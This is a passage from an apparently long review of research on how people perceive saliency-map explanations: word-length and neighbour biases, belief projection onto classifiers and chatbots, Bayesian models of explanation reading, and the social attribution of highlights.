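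With SHAP scores, the only group with a significant effect was right neighbours within a phrase, the one group that had not mattered before. These neighbours produced assimilation when the rated word had a low score and contrast when it had a middling one. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the SHAP scores of adjacent words are related to each other, while random scores are not. They also stress that, across the experiments, left and right neighbours had different effects, phrases mattered, and the effect depended on the rated word's own colour.

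The evidence here is weaker than the evidence for word length. Two of the three significant results with random colours were close to the usual 5% cut-off (p = 0.038 and p = 0.049), and the experiment with real scores did not reproduce any of the three. The patterns did hold when the team changed the statistical definition of a phrase. It seems safe to say that neighbouring colours can affect a rating, but these results are not yet enough to predict whether a particular neighbour will raise or lower it.

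Jacovi and colleagues draw on psychological research on judgement to explain why phrases behave differently. People who attend to the whole of something tend to judge its parts as more alike, and people who attend to details tend to judge them as more different. Reading "New York" as one name would encourage the first tendency, and looking at two unrelated words would encourage the second. Part of the contrast might have a simpler visual cause, since a pink patch can look paler next to a deep red one than it does alone. But that visual effect doesn't depend on grammar, so it cannot explain why phrases make a difference.

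### Which effects came back

The 2023 experiments also retested most of the factors from 2022. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect on ratings in each experiment.

| Factor | English reviews, random scores, 2022 (50 readers) | German sentences, random scores, 2022 (25 readers) | English Wikipedia, random scores, 2023 (64 readers) | English Wikipedia, SHAP scores, 2023 (36 readers) |
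|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour strength | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Word length | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Order of presentation | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sentence length | yes | yes | no | no |
| Rank within the sentence | yes | no | no | yes |
| Position in the sentence | no | yes | no | no |
| Capital letters | no | yes | yes | unclear |
| Grammatical role | no | yes | yes | unclear |
| Word frequency | no | no | no | no |
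| Sentiment | yes | not tested | not reported | not reported |

Besides colour, only word length and order of presentation had an effect every time. Word length also mattered in the third experiment of the 2022 paper, which used integrated gradients and compared coloured words with bars. Sentence length and rank had an effect only some of the time, as one might expect if both imperfectly measure the same habit of comparing shades.

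The two entries are unclear because of a problem in the publication. Jacovi and colleagues write that capital letters and grammatical role had significant effects with SHAP scores too, but the statistics they print for capital letters appear to give p = 0.71, which is far from significant, and the row for grammatical role looks like a misprint.

A more general weakness of the repeat is that the same five researchers wrote both papers and used the same question and type of analysis, so an error in the question or the analysis would affect all the results alike. Later work by others has touched on the subject without repeating the measurement. *Eye Tracking on Text Reading with Visual Enhancements* (2024) examined how highlights and small graphics change the way 12 people read a text, but the highlights did not explain a model. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) is more closely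 related, as it asked people how helpful they found highlighted words in medical documents. The answers depended on both the visual form of the highlighting and the type of article, although the helpfulness scores peaked at only about 3 out of 5. This supports the general claim that visual form matters, but the study measured helpfulness rather than perceived importance, so it doesn't show whether long words look more important than short ones.

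### Why a longer word might look more important

Designers of text displays studied how to mark words long before anyone tested saliency maps in this way. Strobelt, Oelke and colleagues examined background colour alongside bold type and other typesetting conventions in *Guidelines for Effective Usage of Text Highlighting Techniques* (2016). But the closest parallel to the word-length effect comes from research on word clouds, where type size represents a number.

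Alexander, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Perceptual Biases in Font Size as a Data Encoding*, showed people a word cloud with two words in darker grey and asked which was in larger type. This question has a correct answer, unlike a rating of importance. In one experiment, 31 people compared strings of five and eight letters. When the type sizes differed by one pixel, they chose correctly 86% of the time if the longer string was in larger type and 75% of the time if the shorter string was. When the sizes were identical, they picked the longer string 59% of the time. The instructions had explained the difference between type size and the space a word takes up, so the participants were not simply misunderstanding the question.

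Two of the other experiments tested whether the bias came from a word's width or its number of letters. Pairs of words with the same number of letters but different widths still produced the bias, and accuracy fell from 97.5% to 90.9% when the narrower word had the slightly larger type. With pairs of equal width that differed by three letters, accuracy was 98.2% whichever word had more letters. So people were responding to width, not number of letters. Schuff and colleagues could not have separated the two effects, because width and number of letters always increase together in a fixed-width font.

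If a word's width affects how large people judge its type to be, the width of a red box may well affect how red they judge it to be. There is some direct evidence that size affects how people see colour. *Modeling Color Difference for Visualization Design* (Szafir, 2017) confirmed that people find it harder to tell two colours apart on small marks than on large ones, and found that long, thin marks such as bars make it easier. *Measuring the Separability of Shape, Size, and Color in Scatterplots* (Smart and Szafir) also found that perceptions of size and colour depend on each other. The box behind a word is a small, elongated mark, so a pale pink should be harder to distinguish from white on "ok" than on "terrible", which would lower the ratings of short, faintly coloured words.

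That accounts for only part of the effect. A colour can be harder to distinguish without looking less red, and a full red should be easy to recognise even on a two-letter word. Vision research has often found that larger areas of colour look brighter, but its results on saturation, which represented the score here, are mixed. The visual explanation is plausible for the first half of the English curve, but none of this research predicts the second half, where ratings fall again after eight characters.

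Some designers now know about the bias and accept it. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (2024) presents a tool that marks important words in shades of yellow and mentions that the tool does not correct for word length.

### How large the distortions are

In the 2022 English experiment, the test statistic F was 729 for colour strength, 4.2 for word length and 4.4 for rank. F indicates how strongly the data contradict the idea that a factor has no effect, not how far the factor moves the ratings. It also depends on the number of ratings and on what else is in the model. These values therefore don't show that colour had 170 times the influence of word length. Likewise, F for word length was 16.4 in the 2023 experiment with random colours, but this doesn't show that the bias had quadrupled.

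A better guide is how far each estimated curve moves on the latent scale. Schuff and colleagues show this in graphs, where the curve for colour covers by far the widest range, but they give no numbers in the text for the other curves. A single number for word length would be of limited use anyway, because the effect of word length depends on how red the word is. This was one of 11 interactions found among the 28 possible pairs of factors.

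The effects of capital letters and grammatical role in German can be compared with the thresholds, which lie about 1.7 units apart on average, so 1.7 units is roughly one step on the seven-point scale. A capital first letter added 0.41 units, about a quarter of a step. An expression of time such as "today" scored 1.70 units above a punctuation mark of the same colour, or about one step, though the uncertainty runs from about a third of a step to more than one and a half. Most people would expect "today" to matter more than a comma. The advantage of a time expression over the subject of a sentence was smaller, at about 0.7 of a step.

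Effects of this size can reverse the apparent order of importance of two words with similar shades, but they will not make a white word look more important than a deep red one. In the experiments on type size, the bias likewise mattered when the true difference was small. With real English words, accuracy was 87% when the shorter word's type was 5% larger and 99% when it was 15% larger.

Small differences in colour may be common in practice. When Jacovi and colleagues replaced random scores with SHAP scores, the F value for colour strength dropped from 581 to 19, a much steeper fall than for word length (16.4 to 4.4) or order of presentation (22.0 to 6.5). The smaller number of participants explains some of the drop, but the SHAP scores were also less evenly spread from white to full red than the random ones. If a real map has one or two strong colours and many pale ones, most of the words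 differ little in colour, and irrelevant influences have relatively more effect. This needs a proper test, since most of the evidence that colour dominates comes from random maps.

### Whether a shifted rating is a misreading

No rule converts a score of 0.5, shown as half saturation, into a rating from 1 to 7, so nobody can say which rating is correct. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge this and look for inconsistent ratings instead. If two words have the same score and differ only in length, but people rate the longer one higher, at least one of the ratings reflects something other than the score.

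The argument is convincing for word length but weaker for rank, because comparing the shades in a sentence can be sensible. Many designers scale the colours within each sentence, as in the soup review example, and the colours then show only how the words in that sentence compare. A reader who has not been told how the scale works has no reason to treat full red as a fixed maximum.

The effect of order may come from a change in how people use the rating scale rather than in how they read the map. Someone who gives a medium red a 4 at the start and a 5 an hour later may see the colour and its importance the same way both times, but have become more willing to use the upper end of the scale. The model's random effects account for generous and strict raters, and its curve for order describes how the average rater's scores change, but neither can distinguish a change in people's impressions from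 a change in how they report them.

Some people evidently also weighed the colour against what they already believed, because the question asks how important they *think* the word was to the model. Attribution methods make mistakes, so a person who sees a full stop in deep red might reasonably suspect the explanation and answer with a 3. This caution can only look like bias in an experiment with random scores, but it might bring the reader closer to the truth when the scores come from a real but imperfect method.

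Ratings also don't measure how readers use an explanation. Someone who overrates "disappointing" by half a step may still predict the model's next output just as well, and neither paper measured how accurately readers make such predictions. A simpler experiment could separate how people see the colours from how they judge importance. It would show people two coloured words and ask which is redder, as Alexander and colleagues did with type size, then ask which word mattered more to the model. If people favour long words only on the second question, better colours will not help, because readers already see the colours correctly but judge importance differently.

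## Readers compare the explanation with the one they would have given

Schuff and colleagues suspected that belief projection caused the higher ratings of emotional words. Belief projection may also shape what readers conclude from a whole saliency map. In this view, a reader forms an opinion about a picture, expects the model to share it, and then checks whether the map marks what they would have marked.

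*Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) defined "cognitive anthropomorphism" as the expectation that machine intelligence has the same nature as human intelligence, and used it to explain why image classifiers often surprise their users. For example, people recognise a partly hidden object by inferring the rest of it, and may assume that a classifier does the same. A group based at Rutgers University measured this kind of expectation and built a mathematical theory of how a saliency map changes it.

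### Guessing what the model will answer

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, told people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk that a robot had learned to classify images but sometimes made mistakes. The robot was a version of ResNet-50. For each of 150 photographs, participants predicted which of two labels the robot would give, such as "barn" or "flagpole", and got no feedback. One label was always correct, and if the model had made a mistake, the other was its actual answer. The analysis covered 631 people.

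The team chose 100 photographs that the model had got wrong and 50 that it had got right. Someone who recognised every object and assumed the model did too would therefore predict all 50 correct answers and none of the 100 mistakes, scoring 33%. Someone who guessed would get about half of each kind right.

Participants were divided among 15 conditions. Some saw real category names, while others saw only "Category A" and "Category B". Some also saw example photographs from each category. In conditions with saliency maps, the maps appeared either as rainbow colours over the photograph or as a blur over its unimportant parts. Results did not differ significantly between the two styles, so the main analysis combined them.

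Bayesian Teaching, the method that produced the explanations, treats an explainer as a teacher who chooses the material most likely to lead a learner to a particular conclusion. For a photograph $x$, a target answer $y$ and a set of examples $E$,

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(E \mid y, x) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(y \mid E, x)$$

To make a saliency map, the team treated pixels as the examples. This is essentially the RISE method with differently shaped masks. The map is the average of 1,000 random masks, each weighted by the probability that ResNet-50 gave to the answer when that mask was applied. If the network assigns "flagpole" a probability of 0.9 when one mask leaves the pole visible and 0.1 when another hides it, the first mask counts nine times as much and the pole stands out in the map. The "learner" in this calculation is the network itself, so although the method is described as teaching,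 the maps take no account of what a human reader believes.

The table compares people who got no explanation with people who got category names, well-chosen examples and maps.

| | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation accuracy when the model was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Simulation accuracy when the model was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Simulation accuracy overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

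Without an explanation, people behaved much as if they assumed the model always agreed with them. When shown an explanation, they correctly predicted more of the model's mistakes but fewer of its correct answers.

A separate analysis of all 15 conditions isolated the effect of the maps. Seeing a map raised the odds of correctly predicting the model's answer by about half when the model was wrong, but cut them by more than 40% when it was right. In both cases, people who saw maps were less likely to predict that the model would choose the true label, which was presumably their own answer too. Yang and colleagues suggest that the maps highlighted senseless or ambiguous features, such as thin metal strips that could belong to an electric fan or a buckle. Well-chosen examples, by contrast, improved predictions when the model was right and had no clear effect when it was wrong.

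Much of this looks like a general rise in suspicion. Someone who doubted the model more would also predict more of its mistakes and fewer of its successes. If explanations help people tell mistakes from successes, they should raise doubt mainly about the mistakes. People without an explanation predicted the true label for 85% of the photographs the model got right and 67% of those it got wrong, a difference of 18 points. People with the full explanation did so for 79% and 56%, a difference of 23 points, so they were only modestly better at telling mistakes from successes.

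The overall gain also depended on how many of the model's mistakes the team included in the test. The full explanation raised simulation accuracy by 11.4 points when the model was wrong and lowered it by 6.4 points when the model was right. If those effects stayed the same, the explanation would lower overall accuracy for any model that was wrong less than about 36% of the time.

### From projection to a formula

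Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed a formula for what readers will predict after seeing a map. It uses Bayes' rule, which combines a prior (what someone believed beforehand) with a likelihood (how well the new evidence fits each possibility):

$$P(c \mid \mathbf{e}, x) = \frac{p(\mathbf{e} \mid c, x)\,P(c \mid x)}{\sum_{c'} p(\mathbf{e} \mid c', x)\,P(c' \mid x)}$$

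Here $x$ is the photograph, $\mathbf{e}$ is the saliency map and $c$ is a label the model might have given. The result is how strongly the reader believes, after seeing the map, that the model chose $c$.

The theory's prior $P(c \mid x)$ comes from the predictions of people who see no explanation. If 70% of them predict that the model will answer "toaster", the prior for "toaster" is 0.7.

The likelihood $p(\mathbf{e} \mid c, x)$ represents how probable it is that readers would have produced this map themselves to justify label $c$. Since this can't be observed directly, the theory estimates it from drawings. Other people outline the parts of the photograph that matter for each label, and averaging their outlines gives a projected map $\mathbf{e}^P$ for that label. The theory then measures how closely the model's map resembles the projected one, using cosine similarity:

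$$s_c = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,e^P_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i e_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (e^P_i)^2}}$$

The sum is over the pixels. The similarity is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern and 0 if they do not overlap. Multiplying every score in a map by the same number does not change the similarity, so it depends on where the colour falls and in what proportions, not on how strong the colour is overall.

In a hypothetical photograph with three equal regions, the model's map gives the regions scores of 0, 0.75 and 1. People who explain "quill" outline only the third region, so their projected map is 0, 0 and 1, and its similarity to the model's map is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. People who explain "toaster" all outline the first region, and some include the second, so their projected map is 1, 0.58 and 0, and the similarity is about 0.3.

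The last step turns similarity into a likelihood:

$$p(\mathbf{e} \mid c, x) = \lambda\, \exp\!\big[-\lambda(1 - s_c)\big]$$

The exponential comes from a law that the psychologist Shepard proposed in 1987. People who have learned something about one object tend to apply it to similar objects, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially as the objects become less alike. The decay rate $\lambda$ sets how fast it falls and is the only number in the theory that has to be fitted to readers' answers.

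A calculation with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. The prior is 0.7 for "toaster" and 0.3 for "quill", the decay rate is 5, and the similarities are 0.3 and 0.8, from the three-region photograph. The factor $\lambda$ in front of the exponential is the same for both labels, so it cancels out.

- Toaster: $0.7 \times \exp(-5 \times 0.7) \approx 0.7 \times 0.030 = 0.021$
- Quill: $0.3 \times \exp(-5 \times 0.2) \approx 0.3 \times 0.368 = 0.110$

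The reader's probability for "quill" is then $0.110 / (0.110 + 0.021) \approx 0.84$. A reader who leaned towards "toaster" now thinks the model probably answered "quill".

The same calculation in terms of odds makes it easier to see what the theory implies:

$$\frac{P(\text{quill} \mid \mathbf{e}, x)}{P(\text{toaster} \mid \mathbf{e}, x)} = \frac{0.3}{0.7} \times \exp\!\big[5\,(0.8 - 0.3)\big] \approx 5.2$$

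Only the difference between the two similarities matters. With these numbers, the reader changes their mind once the map's similarity to the quill drawing exceeds its similarity to the toaster drawing by just 0.17.

If the map resembles both drawings equally, or neither, the belief stays at 0.7 for "toaster". But if the map coloured only a patch of blank wall, many readers would take this as a sign that the model was confused and had probably made a mistake. The 2021 study explained the benefit of maps partly in this way, but the 2022 formula has no term for this inference.

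### How well the formula predicted readers

Yang and colleagues tested the theory with 89 photographs, of which ResNet-50 had classified 30 correctly and 59 incorrectly. As before, participants chose between the true label and one other. The analysis included 41 people who saw no map and 46 who did. The team registered its hypotheses before collecting the data.

People who saw no map predicted the true label 73% of the time, although the model had given it for only 34% of the photographs. The average simulation accuracies were as follows:

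| | Model wrong (59 photographs) | Model right (30 photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| No map (41 people) | 33% | 86% |
| Map (46 people) | 47% | 83% |

Seeing a map raised the rate at which people correctly predicted the model's answer by 14 percentage points when the model was wrong, and lowered it by about 3 points when the model was right. These maps helped people distinguish mistakes from successes more than the 2021 explanations had. People predicted the true label more often for photographs the model got right than for those it got wrong, and the maps widened that gap from 19 points to 30. Even so, people with maps anticipated the model's mistakes slightly less often than they would have by tossing a coin.

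Results for individual photographs varied widely around these averages. For 33 of the 89 photographs, people who saw the map made worse predictions than people who did not. The theory is meant to predict these failures as well as the successes. For example, a map might mislead people by highlighting the area they would expect it to highlight for the wrong answer.

Across the 89 photographs, the theory's predictions of simulation accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the accuracy people achieved, so the theory put the photographs in nearly the right order. The team had not preregistered this analysis.

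The team also compared the theory with three versions of it, each with one component changed. They fitted the decay rate on 88 photographs, predicted people's answers for the remaining one, and repeated this for every photograph. They measured error as the squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people who chose a label.

| Changed version | Increase in squared error | 95% confidence interval |
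|---|---|---|
| Prior only, with the map ignored | 0.014 | 0.004 to 0.024 |
| Pixel-by-pixel differences instead of cosine similarity | 0.005 | 0.001 to 0.010 |
| A likelihood that does not rise steadily with similarity | 0.015 | 0.005 to 0.025 |

The first comparison is the most informative because it shows that the particular map a person sees affects their answer roughly as the theory predicts. The evidence for cosine similarity, the psychologically preferred measure, is weaker. The version that used pixel-by-pixel differences still outperformed the prior alone by about 0.009, so most of the improvement did not depend on cosine similarity. That version also scaled the maps differently, so the comparison tests two changes at once.

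The last version is a weak comparison. Its likelihood is symmetrical around a similarity of one half, so a map that closely matches a reader's drawing counts the same as one that hardly matches it, and nobody believes that people read maps this way. Its failure supports the modest claim that readers are more inclined to predict a label when the map looks more like their drawing for that label, but many curves other than an exponential would also satisfy that claim.

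### How much the prior explains by itself

Much of the 0.86 correlation could come from the prior, so it may be weaker evidence for the theory than it seems. With or without a map, people tended to predict that the model would choose the true label, so they were usually right about the photographs it classified correctly and often wrong about the rest. Any theory in which people mostly choose the true label will reproduce this pattern, even if it is wrong about how they read maps.

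Yang and colleagues do not report the correlation for the prior-only version, but their published averages allow a rough estimate. If accuracy varied about as much from photograph to photograph with maps as without them, the prior alone would have a correlation of around 0.8 with the answers of people who saw maps. (This is an ordinary correlation, so it is not strictly comparable with the rank correlation of 0.86.)

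The theory captures part of how the maps changed simulation accuracy, but a smaller part than the headline correlation suggests. Accuracy changed by an average of 8 points per photograph, with a standard deviation of 17 points. The prior-only version predicts no change, so its squared error should be about $0.08^2 + 0.17^2 \approx 0.035$. The full theory reduced this by 0.014, or about 40%, which lowered the typical error from about 19 percentage points to about 15. Some of the remaining error must be chance, since each figure comes from only about 40 people.

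### What the drawings measured

The likelihood depends on whether the drawings show how people would have explained each label, and the instructions give reason to doubt this. Participants had to enclose the named object for the true label, but for the other label they had to enclose the regions they believed the robot had attended to when it gave that answer. They were therefore asked about the model's reasoning only for the second label.

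A simpler strategy could produce the same results. Readers might look at what the map highlights and choose the label that describes it better, such as "quill" for a feather. They would not need any belief about how the model works, or an explanation of their own to compare with the map. But people asked to outline a quill will draw around the feather, so a map that highlights the feather will resemble their drawing. The theory's similarity measure would then predict readers' choices well even if they never compared the map with an explanation of their own.

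The choice between two labels makes the simple strategy easier, because when the model was wrong, its actual answer was always one of the options. Without those options, a person might look at the highlighted region of a photograph of a toaster and never guess that the model had labeled it a quill.

The team also excluded the drawings of 95 of the 160 people tested for the true labels and 8 of the 80 tested for the other labels. It excluded people whose outlines differed too much from the average, because attentive pilot participants had tended to agree. This rule may have removed careless work, but it would also remove people who sincerely thought other regions were important. The team's preregistered rule was stricter and would have excluded 82% of the first group and 65% of the second. The main results held under both rules.

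The average drawing of one group helped to predict the average answer of another. Because different people made the drawings and the predictions, the study could not show that any individual compared the map with an explanation of their own. A more direct test would ask the same people to draw first and predict later. If readers make this comparison, those with unusual ideas of what matters should also respond unusually to the map.

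### Trust can look like projection

People may have expected the true label because they thought a computer would be good at recognising pictures, not because they assumed it shared their opinion. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people tend to overestimate AI systems' performance relative to their own. They also expected a system's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

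The Rutgers group didn't ask participants in either study what they themselves thought the pictures showed. Instead, the group used the true label, reasonably assuming that people usually recognise everyday objects. So we can't tell whether a participant who predicted "barn" was thinking "I see a barn, so the robot will too" or "the robot will get this right".

The 2021 study tried to address the problem by having seven raters judge how hard each category pair was, based on whether they could match the two names to the pictures. Most people can tell a barn from a flagpole, but fewer can tell a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier. Yang and colleagues argued that if people project their beliefs, they should expect the model to succeed where they find the task easy. Consistent with this, the more familiar a pair was, the better people predicted the model's correct answers and the worse they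 predicted its mistakes. Saliency maps weakened both tendencies, which the team considered its strongest evidence that explanations reduce projection.

The ratings rule out that people ignored the picture when they answered, but not that they simply trusted the model. A person who believes the model never makes mistakes will choose "barn" for the barn but may have to guess between the terriers, because they can trust the model without knowing which terrier it is. Their answers would show the same pattern as those of someone who projects. The ratings also came from seven other people, so they measure how hard a pair is in general, not how hard each participant found it.

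Recording each participant's own label would not separate projection from trust when a question has a correct answer and participants think they know it. Suppose someone mistakes a silky terrier for a Yorkshire terrier and predicts that the model will say "Yorkshire terrier". They may be projecting their own answer onto the model, or they may trust the model to give the answer they believe is correct.

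### Choices with no correct answer

Questions of preference avoid much of this difficulty. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025; revised April 2026) studied whether people project their preferences onto a language model. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine decisions with small amounts of money at stake, such as how much to bet or how much to give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on average when it acted for a human user, and earned a bonus for accurate predictions. The chatbot was OpenAI's language model GPT-4o.

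In one decision, people could give away any part of 100 tokens. They gave 27 on average and predicted that the chatbot would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine decisions, the average prediction was much closer to the average human choice than to the chatbot's choice. This might only show that people expect an AI to behave like people in general. To find out whether individuals projected their own preferences, the team fitted a line for each decision:

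$$\text{prediction}_i = \alpha + \rho \times (\text{own choice}_i - \text{average choice})$$

If people's own preferences had no bearing on their predictions, $\rho$ would be 0. Across the decisions, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. When the decision was how many of 100 tokens to give away, $\rho$ was 0.35, so for the same chatbot, someone who kept everything would predict a gift of about 22 tokens, and someone who gave away 50 would predict about 40.

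To check whether participants were just repeating choices they remembered, the team asked them to predict how much the chatbot would give from 200 tokens, a decision they had not made themselves. Those who had been generous in the other gift decisions still predicted a more generous chatbot. Their betting choices predicted these answers much less well, which suggests that people projected generosity specifically and did not just give high or low numbers throughout.

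In September 2025 the team repeated the experiment with 300 new participants, who predicted the choices of other people. Projection onto the chatbot was on average 0.87 times as strong as projection onto humans. More experience with AI did not noticeably reduce it.

There is still a small chance that trust explains the result, since generous people may see generosity as the sensible choice and expect a good AI to make it. But the result is better evidence than the photographs provide, because it links each person's prediction to their own choice. It supports the prior in the Rutgers theory, but the experiment can't test the likelihood because no participant saw an explanation.

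Research on questions with correct answers points to a related habit. In experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), cited by He and colleagues, people expected a language model to find the same things difficult as humans do. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of how people generalise from a model's right and wrong answers to its likely performance elsewhere. People generalised in consistent ways, but the models' performance did not always match their expectations. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model such as GPT-4 could do worse than a less capable one on the questions people chose to give it.

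### Why readers need expectations at all

Readers need expectations of their own to find mistakes with a saliency map, so projection is not simply a habit that explanations should remove. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) made this argument formally. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* distinguishes three things a reader might want to know about a given input: the correct answer, the model's answer, and whether the model is wrong.

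Their first theorem concerns readers who have not seen the model's answer. An explanation can help them predict it, even if they know nothing about the subject, because the explanation carries information about the model. The second theorem concerns readers who already know the model's answer. For them, an explanation computed from the model alone can't reveal whether that answer is correct. If $Y$ is the correct answer, $X$ the input, $g$ the model and $E$ the explanation, then

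$$P(Y \mid X, g, E) = P(Y \mid X, g)$$

The explanation is computed from the input and the model, so it adds no information about the correct answer beyond what they contain. To detect a mistake, the reader needs some knowledge of the task, which Chen and colleagues call intuition.

They illustrate this with an alien who understands no human language and has to sort texts by topic. If the word "basketball" is highlighted, the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the category "sports", but it can't judge whether the association is sensible. A person who sees the model file a text under "sports" because of the word "the" will immediately suspect a mistake. Baer and colleagues used random curves to put people in nearly the alien's position, and some participants learned to predict the supposed AI's answers, as the first theorem allows.

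*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) makes a similar point about advice from AI systems. A person can check a suggested route through a maze only if they know what counts as a valid path.

The 2021 results fit this argument. When the model was wrong, saliency maps helped more with familiar categories than unfamiliar ones. Someone who knows what a barn looks like can notice that the map highlights the weathervane more than the building, but someone who can't tell two terrier breeds apart doesn't know which parts of the dog should matter.

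Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment with 242 people in the United States. Each participant read eight short profiles and judged whether the person described earned more than $50,000 a year. They were shown a supposed model's answer, with the feature that had influenced it more highlighted. The features were labeled education and age for one group and "feature A" and "feature B" for the other, so the second group could use little of their own knowledge. People agreed with the model 71% of the time with the generic labels and 54% of the time with the real ones.

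The study's design partly explains the size of this difference. Half of the model's answers contradicted what most people would expect, such as a low income for a young person with a master's degree. People who understood the features had a reason to reject those answers. If the model had usually given sensible answers, the difference between the two groups might have been much smaller or might have reversed.

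A further comparison separates the effect of the explanation from that of the answer. It covers the 70 people who thought, as the team had assumed, that education and age both raised income and that education mattered more. When the model gave the answer these people would expect, they agreed 91% of the time if the explanation highlighted education and 84% of the time if it highlighted age. An explanation that went against their intuitions therefore reduced agreement by about 7 points.

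The model's answer had a far larger effect. When it was the opposite of what these people would expect, agreement fell to 22% if the model highlighted education and 25% if it highlighted age. People did compare the explanation with their own view of what mattered, in line with the projection theory, but they relied mostly on whether the model's answer matched theirs. Whether this leads people to confirm their prior beliefs in real decisions is a separate question.

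The 2022 theory assumes that readers could have drawn a saliency map themselves. Most patients, unlike an ophthalmologist, could not outline the parts of a retinal photograph that suggest disease, so the theory has no projected map from which to predict how they will interpret the colours. Yang and colleagues tested the theory only on photographs of nameable objects and noted that extending it to text and tables would require more experiments.

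## A highlight shows where the model looked but not what it means

Belief projection happens when an explanation gives no reasons and readers supply their own. A saliency map shows the location and strength of each mark but gives no reasons. Some researchers think this is the main fault of saliency maps. They argue that even if the scores were perfect, the colours ideal and the reader free of preconceptions, the reader would still have to guess why the marked part mattered and what the output would have been without it.

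### Who marked the text, and why

People usually assume that someone highlighted a text for a purpose. A student might mark what to learn, and a lawyer what supports a case. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that people read a model's highlights the same way. They use the term social attribution for the habit of attributing goals and beliefs to whatever produced a behaviour. Causal attribution instead traces which step led to which. An explanation can describe every step correctly and still mislead readers who infer the wrong purpose.

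The test case is a text classifier with two parts. A selector picks out some of the words, and a predictor classifies the text using only those words. The highlights mark the words the selector picked. Researchers had generally accepted such highlights as faithful because the predictor provably received only the highlighted words.

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a classifier of this kind that labels the following film review negative and highlights only the word "disappointed":

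"Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

One reader takes the highlight as a summary and assumes that the system reduced the review to the part that mattered before deciding, so the other words played no role. This reader expects the label to stay negative if "Iran" becomes "Hawaii". Another reader takes the highlight as evidence that the system picked out to support a decision it had already made. Other words may have contributed to that decision, so this reader can't tell whether changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would change the label.

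In the example, the change turns the label positive. The selector had learned that "Iran" predicts negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases such as "not disappointed". But its developers had trained it to imitate highlights made by people, who would avoid giving a country as their reason. It therefore uses "Iran" to choose the label but sends "disappointed" to the predictor. It sends that word only when it has chosen a negative label, so the predictor can safely treat the word as negative. The highlight meets the accepted standard of faithfulness, but a reader who takes it for a summary is wrong, and one who takes it for evidence doesn't learn that the label depended on "Iran".

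The positions of the highlights can also carry information that readers would not think to look for. Jacovi and Goldberg trained a separate program to guess a classifier's decision from the pattern of marked and unmarked positions, without seeing any words. On film reviews with two possible labels, it was right 69% of the time for one classifier and 54% for another (chance was 50%). On news articles in four categories, it was right 35% to 42% of the time (chance was 25%). They acknowledge that this does not prove the classifier's own predictor used the pattern, but nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

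Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order, so that the model decides from the full text before a selector picks words. A check then confirms that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. This guarantees that the highlighted words are evidence, but not that they include all the evidence or that readers will interpret them as evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg thought people could reasonably read a highlight as a summary or as evidence, based on research into how humans explain things to each other.

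Post-hoc saliency maps fit neither reading well. Integrated gradients and SHAP score every word after the model has decided, so they don't condense the text beforehand or choose words to make a case. But a reader could still take a map with two dark words and many pale ones for either. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) takes up the argument and holds that the evidence a method extracts from a model has no meaning until it is interpreted.

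### What people expect an explanation of behaviour to contain

In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) described more precisely what readers have to fill in for themselves when they see a highlight. Folk concepts of behaviour are the everyday categories people use to explain why someone did something. The team took these categories from psychological research and illustrated them with a self-driving car that hits a wall. Dirt on the camera made the car's software mistake a 20 km/h sign for a 50 km/h sign, so the car drove too fast, and a bump in the road threw it off course.

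- The sign, the camera and the dirt are *representation causes*, things in the world that shaped how the software represented its situation.
- The belief that the limit was 50 km/h is the *internal representation*.
- The bump is an *external cause*. It contributed to the crash without affecting what the software represented.
- A *contrast case* is the alternative against which a cause counts as a cause. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

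Feature attribution identifies a representation cause, the part of the input that made a difference, but it usually leaves out the model's internal representation of that part and, for text, the contrast case. Suppose a model labels the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" positive and the explanation highlights "Mexican". The model may have represented the word as a country's cuisine, with "Indian" as the natural alternative, or as a type of food, with "fish" as a possible alternative. The highlight is the same either way, but readers who guess differently will make different predictions about the next review.

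In another of the team's examples, the explanation highlights a pronoun such as "she". A reader may conclude that the model responded to gender when it only used the pronoun to identify the person it refers to. The reader would expect the model to treat every "she" alike, and would be wrong whenever the pronoun referred to someone else.

Jacovi and colleagues call an explanation successful if further observations don't contradict the reader's idea of the model. By this definition faithfulness is useful but not strictly necessary, so they disagree with researchers who put correct scores first. A false idea of the model should eventually conflict with something the model does, so the disagreement may be smaller than it looks. But that only helps readers who see more of the model's behaviour, and many people see one decision and one map.

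The analysis identifies possible mistakes but does not measure how often readers make them. It also assumes that people treat the model as if it had a mind. Someone who sees it as a calculator may not look for an internal representation, but would still need a contrast case to know what a highlight implies.

### Whether changing a marked part would change the output

A highlight doesn't reliably show whether changing a word would change the output. Readers most naturally imagine the marked part being different, so they tend to conclude that the output would change without a strongly coloured word and that pale words could change without affecting it.

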